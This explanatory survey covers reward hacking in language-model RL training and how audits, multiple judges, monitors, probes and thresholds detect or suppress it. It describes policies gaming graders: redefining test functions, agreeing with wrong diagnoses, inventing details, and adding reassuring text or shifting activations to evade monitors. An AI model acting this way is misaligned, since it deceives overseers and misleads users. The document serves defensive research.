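On new LeetCode problems, policies trained with low-pass audits hacked at most 0.3% of answers, compared with 49–62% for those trained with random group audits. Accuracy on those problems didn't differ detectably. In a single comparison on the arithmetic task, with a budget of 28%, the hacking rate was 0.08% with low-pass audits and 50% with random group audits. Low-pass audits also raised accuracy on new arithmetic problems by 5.3 points.

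Random audits can work if each correction is scaled up to represent the answers that nobody checked. In the arithmetic task, this brought hacking below 1% with about the same number of checks. But the scaled corrections are noisy, and the resulting policies scored 6 to 12 points lower on new problems than those trained with low-pass audits.

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes works only if it covers enough passes. In the LeetCode runs, checking 20% of passes stopped hacking, but checking 10% left 40–45% of answers hacked. These audits can also start too late. In the runs without the extra penalty, hacking spread until over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 of 16 passes. By then, the groups with the fewest passes held no more hacks than groups chosen at random.

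Random audits did much worse here than in the experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, perhaps because the rewards were so different. A coding hack receives the full reward for a pass, and its advantage depends heavily on the rest of the group. Wang, Du and colleagues used graded scores and didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so missing any one answer probably mattered less.

The low-pass rule needs only the number of passes, so a developer could use it with any judge that returns pass or fail. With rubric scores, a natural equivalent is to audit the answers that score furthest above their group's average. In the earlier medicine example, this would pick out the vague remark about dosage. However, Li, Wang and colleagues assume that the stronger check is reliable, and they warn that a check with blind spots would push the policy towards them. This is a concern when the check is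 another language model.

### Using disagreement inside the reward

A second judge can also change the reward directly, without an audit. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. From each judge's token probabilities they calculated the mean rating $E$ and the variance $V$. The reward is the average of the two means, each weighted by

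$$\frac{1}{1+V}$$

and then divided by 5. Suppose one judge is split evenly between 4 and 5, and the other is certain of 4. The first has a mean of 4.5, a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 0.8, while the second has a mean of 4 and a weight of 1. Their weighted average is 4.22, so the reward is 0.84.

If the judges' ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the answer receives the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so it contributes nothing to the update. The best fraction in the medical experiments was 0.3, or 1.2 points on the five-point scale.

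Dropping answers on which the judges disagree prevents training from reinforcing an exploit that fools only one judge, but unlike an audit with a penalty, it doesn't discourage the exploit. It also removes the credit for a good answer that one judge misunderstood. Liu, Harrington and colleagues note that the dropped answers could include some where only one judge noticed a safety problem.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics and tested it on the English part of HealthBench.

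| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, the best single judge | 0.339 |
| Average of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.307 |
| The same pair, ignoring disputed answers | 0.347 |
| Weighted average of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.330 |
| The same pair, ignoring disputed answers | 0.364 |

Both pairs of judges beat the best single judge only after the disputed answers were removed. On a set of hard science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

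The medical gain is also less certain than it looks in the table. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the first pair scored 0.314 when training used every answer, 0.330 when it ignored 5% of them and 0.273 when it ignored 2%. It is hard to see why ignoring 2% would lower the score so much if ignoring 5% raises it. Differences between training runs may explain this, but the reported intervals don't cover those differences because they come from resampling prompts. GPT-4o-mini was also both a training judge and the evaluator, although a judge from another model family ranked the full method first too.

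Adding a second grader to the reward lowered the win rate for Wang, Du and colleagues. When they rewarded each answer with the lower of the two reward models' scores, the win rate fell to 61.4%, below the 66.6% without any safeguard, and the average answer grew from 424 to 728 tokens. Under this method, the policy can still gain from anything that raises both scores.

### When judges make the same mistake

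Suppose two judges both overrate self-praise by 0.3. Their scores agree, and the average is 0.3 too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, generalize this by splitting each judge's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$. If these parts are independent and all individual parts have the same variance, then for $n$ judges

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{n}$$

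$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The shared error $c$ appears only in the first equation. Adding judges doesn't reduce it, and disagreement doesn't reveal it.

More complicated statistics can't solve this problem. If four judges all score an answer 0.9, its quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.6 with all four judges scoring it 0.3 too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two.

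The cost of shared errors can be expressed as the number of independent judges that would give an equally accurate average. If judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four learned reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The true figure for the panel may be higher than 1.5, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any error in that judge makes all four look wrong together.

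Averaging still helped a little. When Afrin and Shihab used judges to choose the best of 32 answers to grade-school math problems, a panel of five picked a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than the average single judge. They also cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing training examples by disagreement between reward models did no better than choosing at random.

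The reward models in the experiments above also shared errors. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both reward models tested by Wang, Du and colleagues scored answers that accepted the suggestion about the same as answers that didn't, while the reference scored the accepting answers 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Comparing the two reward models would have missed most of this sycophancy. It could have exposed the exploit of inventing details about things that don't exist, where their scores differed more. The Qwen model scored such details above an honest admission of uncertainty, while the Llama model scored the two about the same in the Qwen policy's early answers.

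#### Judges from different laboratories

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, provide evidence for and against auditing when judges disagree. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using judges from several laboratories. On training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. Many of these mistakes were therefore specific to the training judge, as they must be for disagreement between judges to trigger an audit.

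The judges' mistaken rejections overlapped much more. Of the right answers that one judge rejected, 76–88% were also rejected by at least two of three judges from other laboratories. If each judge independently rejected 60% of right answers, chance alone would produce a figure of about 65%.

The overlap had a large effect in one category. The training set included 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. With a strict acceptance threshold, one judge rejected 11, and a Llama policy trained with that judge refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 and caused refusal rates of 85% and 95% in the two policies tested. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", the policies usually gave the right capital, so they hadn't lost the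 knowledge.

This shows that judges from different developers can share an error about a whole type of question, which voting doesn't correct. The error isn't reward hacking, and a trigger for overly generous grades wouldn't flag rejected answers. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by type of question before training, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently or that an audit has confirmed.

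#### A policy that also fooled stronger judges

The most serious case is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the reference judge. Some of the small judges gave only a score, while others were trained on the larger model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

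Policies trained with judges that gave only a score learned to hack them. The training judge's scores rose towards the maximum while the reference judge's scores fell, so comparing the two would have revealed the hacking. With judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b, both the training and reference judges' scores rose. The researchers discovered the hacking when they read the policies' answers, which misled the judges without doing what the user had asked.

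Copying the larger model's reasoning seems to have mattered, because when Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, policies again scored well only with the training judge. A reference judge is therefore a poor check on a judge trained on its reasoning, since an exploit that works on one may also work on the other.

But the exploit also worked on an unrelated judge, GPT-4.1, which hadn't supplied the training data and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Policies based on two other models did less well on the benchmark, so the exploit doesn't always transfer this well.

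A disagreement trigger won't select shared errors like these, so a developer needs to audit a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree. If 2% of those answers are hacked, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but the auditor still has to recognize it. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference judges from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. At least some audits of open-ended tasks should therefore use evidence other than a model's opinion, such as a checkable source or a human expert's judgment.

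## After a flag: setting thresholds, combining signals and changing the reward

A developer using any of these signals has to choose its threshold and decide what to do with the answers it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* measured the effects of both choices. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks, each with a flaw in the reward, and ran every experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order.

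| Task | Source of the reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Tests | Redefine the test function so that a wrong solution passes |
| Medical questions | A judge that compares the answer with a physician's | Agree with a wrong diagnosis suggested by the patient |
| Short biographies | Models that extract claims and check them against Wikipedia, and a judge of overall quality | Invent details |

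Only the last two tasks use judges, and in both the researchers built the flaw into the reward formula. An answer that agreed with the patient's wrong suggestion earned half marks, and the number of facts in a biography counted double. The results therefore show how well monitoring works against a known flaw, but they don't measure how often judges have such flaws.

A separate monitor then checked every answer for hacking. It was either a language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

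### From a 0–10 score to a flag

The language-model monitor gave its 0–10 rating in whole numbers. Its instructions described the grading and reward hacking in general, but not the specific flaw.

To turn this rating into a flag, a developer scores answers known to be honest and picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of them. Suppose that, of 1,000 honest answers, 80 score at least 2 and 35 score at least 3. A threshold of 2 would flag 8%, so the developer has to use 3, which flags 3.5%. A finer scale would allow a threshold that flags closer to 5% of honest answers and catches some hacks that this one misses.

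The table shows the monitors' results on held-out answers before training, with thresholds on the 0–10 scale.

| Task | Monitor | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3-235B | 3 | 3.5% | 67% |
| Programming | GLM 5.1 | 4 | 4.2% | 67% |
| Programming | Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 87% |
| Programming | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 11.1% | 84% |
| Medical questions | Qwen3-235B | 7 | 3.2% | 14% |
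| Biographies | Qwen3-235B | 10 | 25.4% | 29% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the maximum score of 10 to 11.1% of honest programming answers, so even the strictest threshold flagged too many of them. Flagging a random 45% of the answers that score 10 would lower the false-positive rate to 5%, but it would also lower recall to about 38%, far below Kimi K2.5's 87% at a similar false-positive rate. If the monitor's interface provides the probability of each possible score, a better solution is to separate the tied answers by their probability-weighted average scores.

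In the biography task, the percentages imply that Qwen3-235B gave the maximum score to 15 of 59 honest answers and 10 of 34 hacked ones, so flagging maximum scores is little better than flagging at random. The sample is also too small to set a threshold precisely, because 5% of 59 honest answers is only about three. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 5% could easily flag from zero to six of those answers.

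A threshold can also fail when it is applied to a different kind of answer. The researchers trained the programming probe on examples of deception from unrelated tasks and set thresholds meant to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On programming answers, they gave 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. A developer should therefore set the threshold using honest answers to the training prompts and check it again as the policy changes.

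### Accuracy before training was a poor guide

The researchers knew which programming answers were hacked, so they could simulate monitors by flipping a random share of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and improved programming at least as well as the real monitors, even though one of the real monitors, Qwen3-235B, was 86% accurate before training. This matches the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where random grading errors did little lasting harm.

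Two real monitors that performed similarly before training also had different effects. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B had accuracies of 85.2% and 85.7% and nearly identical recall. After training, the policies solved 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and 12.7% with Qwen3-235B. More capable monitors generally lost less accuracy during training, but the researchers tested only four. Letting the monitor reason before scoring improved Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

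The researchers also looked for features that helped hacked answers evade the monitor, Qwen3-235B. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacked answers without a monitor and 29% with one, although the monitor had instructions not to trust them. This suggests that the policy learned to add reassuring text, but the correlation between such explanations and the monitor's accuracy was only −0.03.

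The strongest correlations, about 0.13 in size, don't fit that account. The monitor was more accurate on hacked answers that opened with an introduction, and their share rose from 20% to 37% under monitoring. It was less accurate on answers that began directly with code, which became rarer. These features don't explain the monitor's loss of accuracy well, so telling it to ignore them might not restore its accuracy.

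### When a penalty makes hacking unprofitable

In the programming task, a solution that passed the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned another 0.5. The standard response to a flag was a penalty of 3. Let $R$ be the reward for passing, $s$ the share of honest attempts that pass, $P$ the penalty, $\rho$ the monitor's recall and $\phi$ its false-positive rate. Leaving out the 0.5, which nearly every answer earns, the average rewards are

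$$\text{honest attempt: } sR - \phi P, \qquad \text{hack: } R - \rho P$$

Honest work pays better on average if

$$P > \frac{(1-s)R}{\rho - \phi}$$

In the researchers' example, a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, and the policy solves 35% of problems. With a penalty of 3 and the 0.5 included, an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average and a hack 0.8. The penalty has to exceed about 2.4 for hacking to earn less than an honest attempt.

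Qwen3-235B caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of honest answers before training. For honest work to earn more reward than hacking, the penalty would have to exceed 3.06 at the same solve rate, or 3.8 at the policy's starting solve rate of 20%. By this calculation, hacking earned slightly more reward than honest work even before the policy learned to evade the monitor.

The formula also suggests that easier problems might help, because honest work earns more reward when the solve rate is higher. Without a monitor, hacking took over in all runs on the standard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, where the starting solve rate was 49%. In those runs, it took over an average of 70 steps later than on the standard problems. These averages are only a rough guide, because GRPO reinforces hacks most strongly on hard prompts, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

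### Penalizing, dropping and regrading

In an example group of 16 programming answers, 12 are honest failures and 4 are hacks, and a monitor flags three of the hacks. The table shows how far the hacks' rewards are above or below the group's average under different responses to the flags, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Response to a flag | Unflagged hack | Each flagged hack | Sum over all four |
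|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the answer | +2.8 | No effect | +2.8 |
| Penalty of 3 | +2.8 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Penalty of 6 | +3.4 | −2.6 | −4.5 |
| Correct regrading | +2.8 | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Only the penalty of 6 makes hacking less likely on balance. Dropping the flagged hacks removes them from the update, but the missed one still earns full reward, well above the failures. Correct regrading has the same effect as a penalty of 3, since the flagged hacks keep only the 0.5 for compiling. This fits the finding by Li, Wang and colleagues that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first beat auditing in random order only when a caught hack earned less than an ordinary failure.

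The responses to a flag differ most when the flagged solution is correct and honest. Regrading lets the solution keep its 3.5 points, while dropping it wastes it. A penalty of 3 reduces its score to 0.5, the same score as a failure, and a penalty of 6 reduces it to −2.5, which discourages good work. A developer could regrade flagged answers and penalize only confirmed hacks, provided that the second grader is reliable.

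*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* compared penalties and dropping in training, but not regrading. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, while light or infrequent ones didn't stop it at all. Across the experiments, the share of runs that went wrong had a correlation of −0.65 with the monitor's influence on the reward.

But heavy penalties can teach the policy mainly how to lower the monitor's score. When the researchers penalized answers in proportion to the probe's score, at twice the usual weight, the policy degenerated into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs, and its activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. Dropping flagged answers prevented this shift, probably because a dropped answer gives the policy no feedback about the probe. Some runs with dropping still ended in hacking, through answers that the probe couldn't recognize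 in the first place. With language-model monitors, dropping had no benefit.

The same team measured this trade-off in an earlier version of the programming experiment, with three runs per condition. With perfect labels, the trained policy hacked on 0.9% of test answers after dropping and on almost none after penalties. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with dropping and one with penalties. But at equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3).

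Dropping answers can also fail suddenly. In one of those earlier runs, the monitor removed more than half of the answers, so the few hacks it missed made up much of what remained. Developers should therefore track how many answers are left in each batch and stop if the number falls sharply.

### Results with judge-based rewards

For the medical and biography tasks, the researchers applied what they had learned from the programming tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, and either used a more capable language-model monitor or switched the probe from penalizing flagged outputs to dropping them.

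In the medical task, the improved language-model monitor lowered the rate of agreement with wrong diagnoses by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, without lowering performance. The improved probe lowered the rate by 22.4 points but also lowered performance by 1.2 points. In held-out tests, the probe's earlier threshold, with a false-positive rate of 10%, had caught only 18% of hacked answers. The new threshold caught 75% but also flagged 48% of honest answers. The small loss in performance is good evidence that many false alarms can be tolerable when the only effect of a flag is that the answer is dropped.

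The biography result was more mixed. The improved language-model monitor reduced hacking by 86.2 points, to its level before training. But Wikipedia supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 49% after training on a reward without the flaw. The researchers counted a biography as hacked if it scored above 0.7 for detail and less than 20% of its claims had support, so a policy could stop hacking and still write biographies in which most claims were unsupported.

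The improved probe reduced hacking in biographies by only 9 points. It caught 68% of hacks in its test data but about 30% of those that emerged during training. The researchers had chosen the thresholds for both tasks using hacked and honest answers from the same kind of prompt. A developer facing an unknown exploit wouldn't have hacked answers to set a threshold with, so recall would probably be worse.

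### Sending suspicious scores to a second judge

Simple rules can determine which answers to regrade. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to evaluate 42 models on tasks involving tools and files. It didn't train any models, so it doesn't show how a policy would respond to the checks.

The main judge contributed to 4,096 of the scores. A program flagged 182 positive scores with little evidence of work, based on how much text the model had written, whether it had called a tool and whether it had saved a file. A second judge from a different model family then reviewed the task, the full record of the model's actions, the files and the main judge's explanation. It found no support for 143 of the flagged scores, and these became zero. The other 39 stayed the same.

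In one case, a model had to save the cause of an author's death in a file. It wrote text that looked like a command to save the correct answer, but the command never ran and the file didn't exist. The first judge gave full credit anyway. A program can detect a missing file without a language model, so a rule requiring the file to exist would be easy to use in training. But a policy might then learn to save an empty file, which would satisfy the rule without completing the task.

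The second judge confirmed 79% of the flags, which is the rules' precision if that judge was right. Recall is unknown because the second judge didn't review the unflagged scores. Setting every flagged score to zero without a second review would also have cancelled the 39 scores that the second judge upheld.

### Combining triggers

Suppose a developer has three triggers, each with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and their results are independent among hacked answers and among honest answers. The table compares different rules for combining them. Precision assumes that 2% of answers are hacked, as in the earlier example.

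| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| Any of the three | 87.5% | 14.3% | 11% |
| At least two | 50% | 0.7% | 58% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.0125% | 95% |

The "any" rule misses a hack only if all three triggers miss it, which has probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. It falsely flags an honest answer if at least one trigger fires, which has probability $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3%. The "all" rule requires all three triggers to fire, so its recall is $0.5^3$ and its false-positive rate is $0.05^3$. The two-of-three rule looks best because it has the same recall as a single trigger and about a seventh of the false-positive rate.

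These figures depend heavily on the triggers being independent. Suppose 40% of hacked answers use a style that none of the triggers can detect, and each trigger catches five in six of the others. Each trigger's recall is still 50%, but the "any" rule catches only about 60% of hacks instead of 87.5%. Adding more triggers of the same kind could not raise that above 60%.

False alarms can overlap too. Suppose one in ten honest answers is unusual, perhaps because it is very long, and each trigger flags half of these and no other honest answers. Each trigger's false-positive rate is still 5%, but the "all" rule flags 1.25% of honest answers, 100 times as many as it would if the triggers were independent. With both kinds of overlap, its precision falls from 95% to about 36%.

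The monitoring experiments give evidence of such overlap. In three of the programming runs, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other models scored the same answers, and their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, although none had served as the monitor in those runs. Several monitors with similar prompts are therefore a weaker safeguard than one would expect from their number.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) also uses a voting rule, in simulated games and control tasks. It builds six detectors and labels an episode as hacked if at least three flag it. With six independent triggers like those in the table, this rule would have a recall of 66% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

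The study didn't use a language-model judge. It also applied the vote only to episodes that experts hadn't labelled, so its precision of 78.4% and recall of 81.7%, measured on 2,156 labelled episodes, don't measure the vote's performance.

### Rewriting the answer to test the score

The same researchers later developed a trigger that changes the answer and checks how the judge reacts. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* describes two kinds of rewrite. One changes the formatting, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points, and keeps the content. The other paraphrases the answer or extracts its key information, and keeps the formatting. If $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_c$ are the average drops in the judge's score after each kind of rewrite, the test statistic is

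$$G = \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta_f + \Delta_c}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer when $G$ exceeds 0.6, because its score then depends mostly on formatting. In an example of a legitimate answer, the drops were 0.08 and 0.15, so $G$ was about 0.35 and the answer passed.

The ratio can mislead when the judge's score barely changes. Drops of 0.02 for formatting and 0.01 for content give $G = 0.67$ and a flag, even though formatting made almost no difference. The ratio can also mislead when a rewrite raises the score. Drops of 0.12 for formatting and −0.31 for content give a negative $G$ and no flag, although the formatting helped the score and the content hurt it. A developer should also require $\Delta_f$ to exceed some minimum and handle negative values separately.

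The researchers combined this test with two others and compared the results with human labels on 1,200 pairs of answers. They report a precision of 74.2%, a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%. However, the precision and recall are identical to those for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Another table in the paper gives the combined detector's precision as 71.7% and its recall as 75.2%. These figures are close to the average of the eight and more credible as an overall result.

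The paper attributes its figures for games and control tasks to the new method, but they exactly match those in the earlier study, so they don't provide independent support for the method.

On the same 1,200 pairs, disagreement within an ensemble of reward models detected hacking with an F1 of 0.687, compared with 0.734 for the combined detector and 0.534 for answer length alone. Disagreement therefore achieved most of the combined detector's improvement over answer length, without any rewriting.

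The second test tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the third checks for correct results reached through invalid reasoning. The next table shows recall for different exploits. The last column gives the recall an "any" rule would achieve with the first two tests if they were independent.

| Exploit | Rewriting | Correlation with humans | Full detector | "Any" rule, if independent |
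|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76% | 48% | 79% | 88% |
| Confident invention of facts | 14% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| Agreeing with the user | 12% | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% | 77% |

Rewriting the format can't reveal an invented fact that survives the rewrite, so it makes sense to combine it with a different kind of evidence. The full detector weighs its three tests instead of flagging whenever one is positive, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Without false-positive rates for each exploit, it isn't clear whether the small gains over the better single test justify the extra flags.

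When the detector found hacking during training, the researchers cut the scores of suspicious answers by 20%, varied the judge or filtered the data. The policy's win rate with human raters rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. This supports acting on the flags, but it doesn't show how well the 20% penalty works alone because several measures contributed to the result.

### Combining score, judge probability and step variance

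A rule that requires an extreme score, low judge probability and high variance across steps can be impossible to satisfy. If the reward is the judge's probability that an answer is correct, no answer can have both a score of at least 0.9 and a judge probability below 0.8.

Step scores can conflict with the final score in the same way. If the reward is the lowest step score, a reward of at least 0.9 means that every step scored between 0.9 and 1, so the variance can't exceed 0.0025. That is far below the variance of about 0.09 from a single slip in the earlier example. If the reward is the last step's score, an answer can have both a high reward and a high variance.

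Even a common statistical threshold may be unreachable. One detector built by Shihab and colleagues flags scores more than three interquartile ranges above the third quartile. If the middle half of a batch's rubric scores lies between 0.6 and 0.8, that threshold is 1.4, but a rubric score can't exceed 1.

An "any" rule avoids these conflicts, and a developer can limit its false alarms without assuming the triggers are independent. The share of honest answers flagged by at least one trigger can't exceed the sum of the triggers' false-positive rates. Setting each of the three rates to a third of 5%, or about 1.67%, keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, as long as honest answers still resemble those used to set the thresholds.

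The stricter thresholds reduce recall, so a trigger that rarely catches hacks wastes a third of the allowance. If an audit shows that step variance catches no hacks on a particular task, the developer can switch it off and give the other two triggers 2.5% each.
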